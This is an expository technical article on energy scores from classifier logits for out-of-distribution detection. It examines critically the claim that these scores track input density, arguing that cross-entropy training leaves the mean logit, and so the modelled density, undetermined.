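# Energy scores from classifier logits as stand-ins for input density

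## The energy score and the task it serves

An energy score is a number computed from a trained classifier's raw outputs and used to measure how closely an input resembles the classifier's training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a way to catch inputs that a classifier should not label, such as a photograph of a house number sent to a model whose only classes are animals and vehicles. They also argued on theoretical grounds that the energy score follows the probability density of inputs, while the usual score of the time does not. Whether the energy score works is a separate question from whether this claim is true.

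### Logits, softmax and temperature

A classifier with K classes turns an input x, say the pixels of an image, into K real numbers f_1(x) ... f_K(x), one for each class. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and of any size, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all K exponentials:

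p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

For three classes with logits (4, 1, 1), the exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 2.72, which sum to 60.03. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045.

Training normally minimizes the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. In the example, the loss is 0.095 if the first class is correct and 3.095 if either of the others is. The formula involves only the probability of the label given the input and has no term for how common the input is.

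Temperature is a positive number T that divides every logit before the softmax. Training normally uses T = 1. At T = 2, the top probability in the example falls from 0.909 to 0.691, but the classes stay in the same order, so the prediction doesn't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's probabilities more uncertain, as measured by entropy. Practitioners use temperature mostly to correct overconfident classifiers and to set how random a language model's text is.

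### Familiar inputs and unfamiliar ones

For any input, the softmax assigns the K classes probabilities that sum to one, so a classifier of handwritten digits will return a digit for a letter, a landscape or static, and may do so with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and found that the predicted class had an average probability of 91%.

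Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling in-distribution inputs from OOD ones. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD if it comes from another. If the detector judges an input to be in-distribution, the classifier answers. Otherwise the system abstains, which can mean switching to a cautious fallback policy or handing the case to a person. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) had these two options in mind for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

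How hard the task is depends a good deal on the OOD inputs. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far OOD inputs plainly differ from them. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For a classifier trained on it, Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred other classes) as near and handwritten digits as far.

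Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished out-of-distribution (OOD) detection from predicting whether the classifier will get a particular input wrong. A badly lit photograph of a cat can be in-distribution, and the classifier may still label it "dog". A perfect OOD detector would accept the photograph and so would not catch the error.

### Three scores

A detector needs one number per input. Three simple candidates use nothing but the logits.

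Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class. They acknowledged that MSP is a poor measure of confidence by itself, as the noise experiment shows, but it tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ones, and that difference is enough for detection.

The maximum logit is the largest f_k(x), without normalization. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it because the MSP can be low for familiar inputs when there are hundreds of classes and many look alike. Given a clear picture of a dog, for example, a classifier may split the probability between two similar breeds, which lowers the MSP even though nothing about the picture is unusual.

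The energy combines all the logits:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

With T = 1, the energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. For the logits (4, 1, 1) the denominator was 60.03, so the energy is −4.095. Familiar inputs should have low, strongly negative energy, so the detector uses the negative energy, here 4.095. A higher score then means a more familiar input, as with the other two scores. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is called log-sum-exp. It behaves like a softened maximum, which is why the result lies just above the largest logit.

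| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 0.909 | 4 | −4.095 | 4.095 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 0.488 | 4 | −4.718 | 4.718 |
| (2, −1, −1) | 0.909 | 2 | −2.095 | 2.095 |

The second row is the dog that could be either of two breeds. Its MSP drops by almost half, its maximum logit doesn't change, and its negative energy rises. In the third row, every logit is 2 lower than in the first. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and lowers the maximum logit and the negative energy by 2 each.

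Liu and colleagues give a real example of two inputs with similar softmax confidence but different energies. A CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. One pair is weak evidence, but it illustrates their motivation for using energy. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might carry information about how familiar an input is.

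The temperature T in the formula does not need tuning. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 1 towards 1,000, the energies of in-distribution and OOD inputs became harder to separate, so they recommend T = 1.

### Setting a threshold and grading a detector

The system accepts an input x if −E(x) > τ, where τ is a chosen threshold, and abstains otherwise. The threshold is usually set so that a large share of a set of in-distribution inputs, most often 95%, passes. This requires no OOD data, which is a practical advantage because nobody has a representative sample of everything a deployed system might meet. But it fixes only one of the two error rates. With a 95% threshold, the system rejects about 5% of in-distribution inputs, while the share of OOD inputs it accepts is still unknown.

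Researchers measure that second rate with FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. FPR stands for false positive rate, and the "positives" in this literature are usually the in-distribution inputs. The other common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

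Suppose a detector scores twenty familiar images and four OOD images. Two of the familiar images score 3 and 5, and the other eighteen score above 8. The OOD images score 1, 2, 6 and 7. A threshold of 4 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD images at 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is the share of the 80 possible pairs of a familiar and an OOD image in which the familiar image scores higher. All twenty familiar images score higher than the OOD images at 1 and 2, and eighteen score higher than those at 6 and 7. The familiar image therefore scores higher in 76 of the 80 pairs, and AUROC is 95%.

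A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still accept half of the OOD inputs, and this is not just an artefact of small numbers. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using cropped images from another photograph collection as the OOD set. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%. The two measures can differ this much because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use, whereas FPR95 depends on the low tail of the in-distribution scores.

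Plain accuracy would be worse than either. If 99 inputs in 100 are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects no unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel prefer AUROC for this reason. They add that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is far rarer than the other, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on how common each kind is.

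### What an energy-based model is

The word "energy" comes from a family of models that borrow their form from statistical physics. An energy-based model assigns a number E(x) to every possible input and defines a probability density from it. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write it as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Inputs with lower energy have higher density. The normalizing constant Z, or partition function, makes the density integrate to one. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that adding the same constant to every energy leaves the density unchanged, because the change in Z cancels it.

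For a single real variable with E(x) = x²/2, Z is √(2π) and the model is a bell curve. For images, Z is impractical to compute. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over about 10^7,398 possible images. A neural network's energy function has no formula that would shorten the sum, and every training step changes both the function and Z. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) note in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that for most energy functions one cannot even estimate Z reliably.

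Z does not affect how inputs rank by density because it is the same for every x. The ratio of two densities depends only on the difference between their energies, so a threshold on energy is equivalent to a threshold on density. This holds if E is the energy of a model that fits the data.

The term "partition function" has a second use, which can be confusing. Mattei and Loureiro treat each class as a physical state whose energy is minus its logit, which makes the softmax denominator a partition function too. This one is a sum over K classes at one fixed input, 60.03 in the example, and is easy to compute. The energy score is minus the logarithm of this sum, so calculating it doesn't require the hard integral over all inputs.

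### From label energies to an input score

Energy functions in machine learning go back at least to the Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines of the 1980s. The modern framing owes much to *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006), where energy measures how badly an input and a candidate answer fit together, and prediction means picking the answer with the lowest energy. The tutorial presents freedom from normalization as the main attraction, because normalized probabilities are hard to compute and an application that only has to choose an answer doesn't need them. It also lists detection as a use. A face detector can compare the energy of the label "face" with a threshold, provided that training makes the energy rise as the image looks less like a face.

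In that scheme, energy belongs to a pair, an input with an answer. Grathwohl and colleagues derived an energy for the input alone. They set the energy of the pair (x, y) to −f_y(x), with one unknown normalizing constant Z for all pairs, and summed the joint density over the labels. This gives an unnormalized density for x, whose energy is minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. Dividing the joint density by the density of x cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. Adding the same number to all the logits for an input also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes the density at that input. Grathwohl and colleagues described themselves as exploiting this "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". They did not assume that standard training would set that number usefully. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, adds to the cross-entropy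 a second objective that raises the density of the training inputs, and it estimates the gradient by drawing samples from the model.

Liu and colleagues kept the formula but dropped the second objective, which they considered unstable and often intractable. They computed the energy from classifiers trained only with cross-entropy, and reported that the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 33% with the energy score, compared with 51% with the MSP. They also proposed fine-tuning a classifier to separate the energies of training data and outliers. The use without fine-tuning made the score popular, since it takes one line of code and no retraining. But this use has the least obvious link to density, because it omits the objective that Grathwohl and colleagues had added to create a density.

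### A warning about signs

Papers use different sign conventions for energy. LeCun and colleagues call the log-sum-exp with a plus sign "free energy". Liu and colleagues do the same when they discuss the training loss, but they define the score with a minus sign. Valdenegro-Toro prints the formula with the minus sign but states that OOD inputs usually get a lower free energy, when under that formula they should get a higher one. The detector's output labels also differ, with 1 meaning "in-distribution" in Liu and colleagues' paper and "out-of-distribution" in Liang and colleagues'. Mixing up these conventions can reverse a score, which turns an AUROC of 95% into 5%.

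From here on, energy means E(x) as defined above, including the minus sign, with T = 1 unless another value is given. The score is the negative energy, −E(x), so more familiar inputs have lower energy and higher scores.

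## The argument that energy tracks input density

A detector with access to the input density p(x) could reject inputs where that density is low. Generative models estimate p(x) directly, but Liu and colleagues consider these models difficult to optimize and argue that an ordinary classifier already ranks inputs as a density would. They support this with a derivation previously published by Grathwohl and colleagues, an argument about how training changes the energy, and an argument that the MSP distorts the density.

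### From logits to a log density

Written out, the joint density that Grathwohl and colleagues start from is

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ_k ∫ exp(f_k(x)) dx

Exponentials are positive, so this is a valid joint density as long as Z is finite, which it is for images because pixel values have limits. Summing over the labels gives a density for the input alone:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z = exp(−E(x)) / Z

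Taking logarithms gives the key equation:

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

A threshold of τ on −E(x) is therefore a threshold of τ − log Z on log p(x), and nobody has to compute Z.

Suppose only three inputs can occur, and a classifier gives them the logits (4, 1, 1), (4, 4, 1) and (2, −1, −1). The sums of exponentials are 60.03, 111.91 and 8.12, so Z is about 180.07. Dividing by Z gives the inputs probabilities of 0.333, 0.621 and 0.045. The logarithms of these probabilities equal the negative energies 4.095, 4.718 and 2.095 minus log Z, which is 5.193.

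The constant is the same for every input to a given network, but it can differ between networks. One reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper pointed out that fine-tuning changes the function f, which makes it hard to compare the energies before and after.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for any function that produces K numbers, including a network with random weights. The density it defines from the logits may not resemble the density of the training data. In the example, the calculation would give 0.333, 0.621 and 0.045 even if the three inputs occurred equally often. The argument needs a premise about training to connect the modelled density with the real one.

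### What cross-entropy does to training inputs

In terms of the pair energy E(x, y) = −f_y(x), the cross-entropy loss for one example is

loss = E(x, y) + log Σ_k exp(−E(x, k))

LeCun and colleagues describe the two terms as opposing forces. Minimizing the first pushes down the energy of the correct answer, while minimizing the second pulls up the energy of every answer in proportion to the probability the model gives it. The second term also pulls up the correct answer's energy, but less strongly than the first pushes it down.

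*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* extends this to the energy of the input, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists among its results that cross-entropy helps lower the energy of in-distribution data. The step from label energies to input energy relies on the correct label's term dominating the log-sum-exp. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) make the same argument for a related score of their own. They argue that training raises the correct label's term, which dominates the sum, so the score rises on training data.

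However, the second term of the loss is the negative energy, −E(x), so minimizing that term alone would raise the energy. Whether the energy falls depends on which of the two terms has the larger effect.

### One gradient step

A single step of gradient descent settles the question, if one makes the simplifying assumption that the step acts directly on the logits. With a small step size η, the correct logit rises by η(1 − p_y) and every other logit falls by η·p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k. The negative energy responds to a change in logit k at a rate of p_k. (The proof in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses this same derivative to show that the energy can't change by more than the logits do.) Multiplying each logit's change by its rate and adding up gives

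change in −E ≈ η · (p_y − Σ_k p_k²)

| Logits | Correct class | p_y | Σ p_k² | Change in −E, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | first | 0.909 | 0.831 | +0.078 |
| (4, 1, 1) | second | 0.045 | 0.831 | −0.786 |
| (4, 4, 1) | first | 0.488 | 0.477 | +0.011 |
| (4, 4, 1) | third | 0.024 | 0.477 | −0.452 |

If the classifier predicts the example correctly, p_y is the largest probability, so Σ p_k² is at most p_y · Σ p_k = p_y. The energy therefore falls, or stays the same if all classes are equally likely. If the prediction is wrong, the energy can rise or fall, and it rises when the classifier is confident in the wrong class. For the logits (4, 1, 1), a step on a wrongly predicted example raises the energy about ten times as much as a step on a correctly predicted one lowers it.

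This largely supports the claim about training data. Accurate classifiers predict most of their training examples correctly, so most steps lower the energy. The negative energy also has a minimum, because the changes to the logits in each step add up to zero and leave their sum fixed. If ten logits all start at 0, the negative energy starts at log 10, or 2.30. This is the lowest value possible for ten logits with that sum, so no sequence of such steps can leave the energy higher than it started. Once the correct class has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the negative energy is 6.12.

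But the direction of the change depends on how predictable the label is, not on how common the input is. Suppose an input appears many times with different labels, and a fraction q_k of those labels are class k. The average change is then η · (Σ q_k p_k − Σ p_k²), which is zero when the classifier's probabilities p_k match the label frequencies q_k. Further training on the input then leaves its energy unchanged on average, however often the input appears.

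The argument that energy tracks density is strongest for inputs whose label is never in doubt. The predicted probability of that label approaches 1 without reaching it, so each training step on such an input still lowers its energy slightly, and common inputs get more steps than rare ones. Even so, a rare input that is easy to classify can end up with lower energy than a common one that is hard to classify.

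### Inputs outside the training set

A detector has to compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, but the calculation above concerns only the training example. Lowering the energy of training data helps detection only if the energy of other inputs falls less.

Nothing in cross-entropy ensures that energy tracks input density. LeCun and colleagues describe the loss as evaluating a "slice" of the energy surface, in which the input is fixed and only the answer varies. CBLL's *Energy-Based Models*, a web page from LeCun's laboratory at New York University, states that the loss doesn't pull the energy of correct answers towards zero, because "only relative values matter". By contrast, the likelihood objective that Grathwohl and colleagues add to cross-entropy lowers the energy of training inputs and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model.

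In a real network, a training step on one example also affects other inputs, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. The final layer computes the logits from features that the earlier layers extract. If only that layer is trained, a step on a photograph of a cat raises the "cat" logit of any other input with overlapping features. An OOD input that the network already labels "cat" with high confidence then gets lower energy too. Whether training creates an energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on the features, which the argument leaves out.

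*Skeleton-OOD* (2024), a paper on recognizing human actions from the positions of body joints, states that cross-entropy pushes down the energy of in-distribution data and then, "in other words", that in-distribution samples will have larger negative energies than OOD samples. The second statement doesn't follow from the first.

### The case against the MSP

Liu and colleagues' other argument compares the energy with the logarithm of the MSP, which is

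log MSP = E(x) + f_max(x)

where f_max(x) is the maximum logit. On familiar inputs, f_max tends to be higher and E lower, so the two terms partly cancel. In Liu and colleagues' example of a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, the energies differ by 4.08. The maximum logits differ by almost the same amount in the other direction, and the logarithms of the two MSPs end up only about 0.01 apart.

Substituting the modelled density for the energy gives

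log MSP = −log p(x) + f_max(x) − log Z

Because f_max varies from input to input, the MSP does not follow p(x), and Liu and colleagues call it a "biased scoring function". This criticism would hold if the logits defined the true density, since the energy would then keep density information that the MSP loses.

However, the p(x) in this equation is still the modelled density. The equation shows that the MSP differs from log-sum-exp, but gives no independent reason to think that log-sum-exp is correct. By the same standard, even the true density of the training data would count as biased wherever it ranked inputs differently from the model. Bias in this sense also does not imply worse detection, because the extra term f_max tends to be higher on familiar inputs, which pushes the MSP in the right direction. The master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) states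 the result more carefully, saying that the MSP is not aligned with the marginal density "of the model".

A newer example suggests that energy may reflect something other than input density. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two in-distribution images from CIFAR-100 that a classifier labelled with almost equal confidence. The classifier labelled the first correctly, with a confidence of 1.0 and a negative energy of 32.49. It labelled the second incorrectly, with a confidence of 0.998 and a negative energy of 14.08, and ranked the correct label 27th. Across the CIFAR-100 test set, negative energy tended to fall as the correct label's rank got worse.

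An image can be difficult without being rare. The one-step calculation offers an explanation that doesn't involve density, since training lowers the energy of examples the classifier gets right and can raise the energy of those it gets wrong. Because the calculation covers training examples and these are test images, the explanation also assumes that the effect extends to similar inputs.

### How the claim spread

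Liu and colleagues describe energy scores as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs" in their abstract and, more strongly, as "provably aligned" in their conclusion. During review, one reviewer asked for a more formal statement of the key observation or a test on synthetic data. Another asked why the energy score should detect OOD inputs so much better than the log density of Grathwohl and colleagues' model, when the two formulas differ only by a constant. Both reviewers later wrote that the reply had dealt with most of their concerns.

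Later papers often treated the claim as established. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeat in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* that the score is "provably aligned with the density of inputs", and they cite this and its good performance as reasons for using it. Their method clips extreme feature values before computing the energy, and they report that this separates familiar and unfamiliar images better. Clipping changes the modelled density, so their result also indicates that the original density could be improved. *Energy-based Domain-Adaptive Segmentation with Depth Guidance* (2024) reproduces the comparison with the MSP, calls the energy "well-aligned with density p(x)", and uses the energy to judge how reliably a network has combined its features.

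The modelled density and the true data density are easy to confuse because both can be written p(x). *FEVER-OOD* (2024) first defines outliers as inputs with low probability under the "true (unknown)" density p(x). It then introduces the free energy as minus the logarithm of an unnormalized density and describes normalization as the way to get "the actual density p(x)", although normalizing would yield the modelled density. Akhavan Attar and colleagues specify the "model-implied" density in their formal proposition, but the sentence leading up to it says that inputs in high-density regions "of the data distribution" receive low energy.

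*Skeleton-OOD* and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) both note that densities estimated by deep generative models are unreliable for OOD detection, and both offer energy as an alternative. But if energy is appealing because it is a log density, there must be some reason to expect this density to be more reliable. Good detection results might provide that reason, but they would support using the score whether or not it is interpreted as a density.

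Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the original energy paper, was more cautious in later work with Burapacheep. They write that scores for classifiers are often heuristic and "cannot be rigorously interpreted as likelihood". Their replacement score is also a log-sum-exp, computed from features scaled to unit length. They prove that it equals the log density of those features, up to scaling and a constant, if all classes are equally common and the features of each class follow a particular bell-shaped distribution on a sphere. However, they still train by maximizing the probability of the label given the features.

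## Why cross-entropy training does not fix the density

Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, and sets of logits with different energies can give the same probabilities. A low loss therefore doesn't determine the energy, or the density that Liu and colleagues infer from it.

### One classifier, any density

Take any function c(x) of the input and add its value to all K logits. The softmax becomes

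exp(f_k(x) + c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x) + c(x)) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The factor exp(c(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Every probability stays the same, and so does the loss on any dataset. In the negative energy, nothing cancels:

log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) + c(x)) = −E(x) + c(x)

The logits (4, 1, 1) and (7, 4, 4) both give probabilities of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045, and a cross-entropy loss of 0.095 if the first class is correct. But the exponentials sum to 60.03 for (4, 1, 1) and 1,205.83 for (7, 4, 4), and the logarithms of these sums, the negative energies, are 4.095 and 7.095. If one input's logits change from (4, 1, 1) to (7, 4, 4) and no other input's logits change, its modelled density rises about twentyfold relative to all other inputs.

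Because c(x) can differ between inputs, it can produce any positive density q(x). Setting c(x) = log q(x) + E(x) makes the new negative energy exactly log q(x). In the earlier example with only three possible inputs, the logits (4, 1, 1), (4, 4, 1) and (2, −1, −1) gave modelled probabilities of 0.333, 0.621 and 0.045. Subtracting 0.623 from every logit of the second input and adding 2 to every logit of the third makes all three equally likely. Adding 5 to the third instead of 2 makes the least likely input by far the most likely. None of these changes affects the classifier's labels or class probabilities.

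Burapacheep and Li prove the same thing in terms of probabilities (Theorem A.1). They write p(y | x) as p(x, y) / p(x) and multiply the top and bottom by a function φ(x). The ratio doesn't change, but the denominator, whose negative logarithm is the energy, becomes p(x)φ(x). So even if one classifier's energy equaled −log p(x), another classifier with identical predictions would have a different energy. Their φ(x) corresponds to c(x) = log φ(x). *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) includes a proof for the simpler case of one constant added to every logit, and notes that such a shift can move the negative energy without limit.

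To make use of this freedom, Grathwohl and colleagues maximize the logarithm of the joint density:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

Cross-entropy is minus the last term. A logit shift changes only the other one, log p(x).

We therefore cannot infer that a network has a good energy function just because it classifies well, although it may have one.

### Splitting the energy

It is possible to separate the part of the energy that depends on the softmax probabilities from the part that doesn't. By the definition of the softmax, log p(k | x) = f_k(x) + E(x). Averaging over the K classes, with m(x) for the mean logit, gives

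−E(x) = m(x) − (1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x)

The last term is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. From the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K, to the softmax distribution p, the divergence is

KL(u ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x)

Substituting this into the previous equation gives an exact identity:

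−E(x) = m(x) + log K + KL(u ‖ p)

| Logits | Mean logit | log K | KL(u ‖ p) | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.099 | 0.996 | 4.095 |
| (7, 4, 4) | 5 | 1.099 | 0.996 | 7.095 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 3 | 1.099 | 0.619 | 4.718 |

The divergence is zero when the classifier gives all classes the same probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. It is lower for the logits (4, 4, 1) than for (4, 1, 1) because the classifier is undecided between two classes in the first case. But the negative energy is higher for (4, 4, 1), only because its mean logit is higher. Subtracting the mean logit reverses the order, giving 1.718 for (4, 4, 1) and 2.095 for (4, 1, 1).

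The number of classes is fixed, so the mean logit is the only part of the energy that can provide information beyond the softmax probabilities. Cross-entropy does not constrain the mean logit. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, uses an equivalent split for language models and describes the common shift as "forward-invisible and backward-inactive" for cross-entropy, meaning that adding the same constant to every logit does not change the loss and the loss has no gradient in that direction.

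The softmax discards only the mean logit. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with an image of a house number, which have negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11, but this example doesn't show that the mean logit is useful. Suppose both images had a mean logit of zero and equal logits for the nine classes other than the predicted one. The top probabilities would then be 0.99996 and 0.997, close to the 1.0 and 0.99 that Liu and colleagues report. The whole difference in energy could come from the nine small probabilities, which would be about ninety times larger for the house number. These probabilities barely affect the MSP, but they are still part of the softmax output.

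### What sets the mean logit

If the loss doesn't determine the mean logit, something else in training must. Most classifiers compute their logits with a linear last layer,

f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where h(x) is the vector of features from the earlier layers, w_k is the weight vector of class k, and b_k is a constant called the bias. Averaging over classes gives

m(x) = w̄ · h(x) + b̄

where w̄ is the mean weight vector and b̄ the mean bias. The mean bias is the same for all inputs, so it can't change how they rank. Only w̄ can make the mean logit differ between inputs.

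For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to w_k is (p_k − y_k) · h(x), where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The p_k add up to one and so do the y_k, so the K gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent multiplies all of them by the same learning rate, so a step can change every weight vector but leaves w̄ unchanged.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, use a symmetry of the loss to show that gradient descent conserves the sum of the weight vectors w_k. Adding the same vector to every w_k doesn't change the loss, so the gradients for the w_k add up to zero. The same holds for the biases. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the sum is still conserved with momentum, which makes each step a running average of past gradients, because an average of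 gradients that add up to zero also adds up to zero.

Weight decay does change the sum, because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The gradient of the loss can offset this shrinkage for an individual weight vector, but the sum has no such gradient. Kunin and colleagues predict that the sum decays exponentially towards zero, at a rate that depends on the weight decay and not on the data. When they trained VGG-16, an image classifier, for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

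Burapacheep and Li trained their CIFAR baselines for 200 epochs with momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0001, and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100, 150 and 180. By a rough calculation that assumes batches of 128 images, w̄ would end at about 2% of its initial length. w̄ is also short to begin with. If the initial weights are independent with mean zero, the average of 100 weight vectors is only about a tenth as long as a typical one.

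Under these conditions, the mean logit is almost the same for every input, whether familiar or not, and the identity reduces to

−E(x) ≈ constant + KL(u ‖ p)

The energy is then a function of all K softmax probabilities, not just the MSP, because the divergence depends on all of them. For example, the softmax outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) have the same MSP but divergences of 0.93 and 2.77. In this case the energy measures how firmly the classifier rules classes out. The modelled density is inversely proportional to the geometric mean of the class probabilities, so how common an input is matters only if it affects those probabilities.

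### Conditions and measurements

The cancellation depends on the optimizer. Adam, an alternative to plain gradient descent, divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. The steps for different classes then have different scales and no longer add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the effect in language models, where each word or word fragment is a class. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters trained with Adam, the mean output vector was 63% to 82% as long as the average individual vector. When they made Adam use one shared scale for all output vectors, the ratio fell to between 1% and 3%.

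They trace the differences in scale to word frequency, which varies by orders of magnitude. An image classifier with equally common classes should drift less, but they did not test one. In later work on language models, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) removes the drift by subtracting the mean vector after every step, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

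Initialization matters more without weight decay, because w̄ then keeps its initial value. The mean logit, w̄ · h(x), still changes because the features h(x) change during training. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, overlook this when they conclude from the zero-sum gradients that the mean logit stays constant. They also report that the mean logits of four CIFAR-100 networks are close to zero (at most 0.025 in absolute value), but each figure is an average over 6,000 random seeds, so large positive and negative values could have cancelled.

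Extra loss terms can also break the cancellation. Energy-margin fine-tuning and the log-sum-exp penalties used in some language models depend directly on the energy, so they have a gradient with respect to the mean logit.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, momentum and weight decay, and plotted the sum of the logits for each training image. The sums were almost zero, as the theory predicts. They then used distillation, training smaller networks to imitate the first network's softmax probabilities. In these smaller networks the sums moved away from zero, and moved further at higher temperatures.

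The second result is hard to explain. The distillation loss also depends only on softmax probabilities, and Chen and colleagues prove that its gradients add up to zero as well. Kim and colleagues attribute the drift to an extra term that appears in the loss at high temperatures, alongside the squared difference between the two networks' logits. But for the mean logit, the extra term exactly cancels the squared difference. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the mean, so it permits a drift but does not cause one. The drift might come from any remaining w̄ multiplied by changing features.

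*Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) also describes the assumption of zero-mean logits in earlier distillation work as "usually empirically violated", so near-zero means may not hold in general. It is therefore better to measure a given classifier's mean logit than to assume it. An easy check is to subtract each input's mean logit before computing the energy and see whether detection gets better or worse.

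### What training may still achieve

Defenders of the energy score can reply that a shift c(x) ruins the ranking of inputs only if a real network learns one, and that the cross-entropy loss does not favor learning one. The architecture and training procedure might still produce an energy that separates inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't.

The score is worth trying because the softmax probabilities may carry a lot of information about familiarity, even if the mean logit is constant. Suppose a network produces short feature vectors for unfamiliar images because it responds to them weakly. With a linear last layer and small biases, short feature vectors give logits that are close together. The probabilities are then closer to uniform, the divergence is smaller and the energy is higher, as detection requires. Energy's advantage over the MSP in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10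 tests would make sense if all ten probabilities together contain more information about familiarity than the largest one does.

But this explanation does not use p(x). A constant mean logit is one of infinitely many choices of c(x), and the optimizer produces it for reasons unrelated to how common the inputs are. In a simple case where the true density is known, it is the wrong choice.

### When log-sum-exp is a log density

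Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that the inputs of each class k follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with its own mean μ_k. All classes are equally common and have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes the width and orientation of the bell. They then take as logits

f_k(x) = −½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

Each logit is minus half the squared distance from x to the class mean, measured in units of the bell's width. The softmax of these logits gives the correct class probabilities, and their log-sum-exp is log p(x) plus a constant, so energy tracks density exactly. If the classes are not equally common, weighting each exponential by the frequency of its class restores the result.

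Morteza and Li also show how easily the result fails. Multiplying out the square gives a term −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x that is the same for every class. That makes it a logit shift. Dropping it leaves

f′_k(x) = μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k

These logits give the same probabilities, so they are just as good for classification, but their energy no longer follows the density. They are also linear in x, so a linear layer can compute them.

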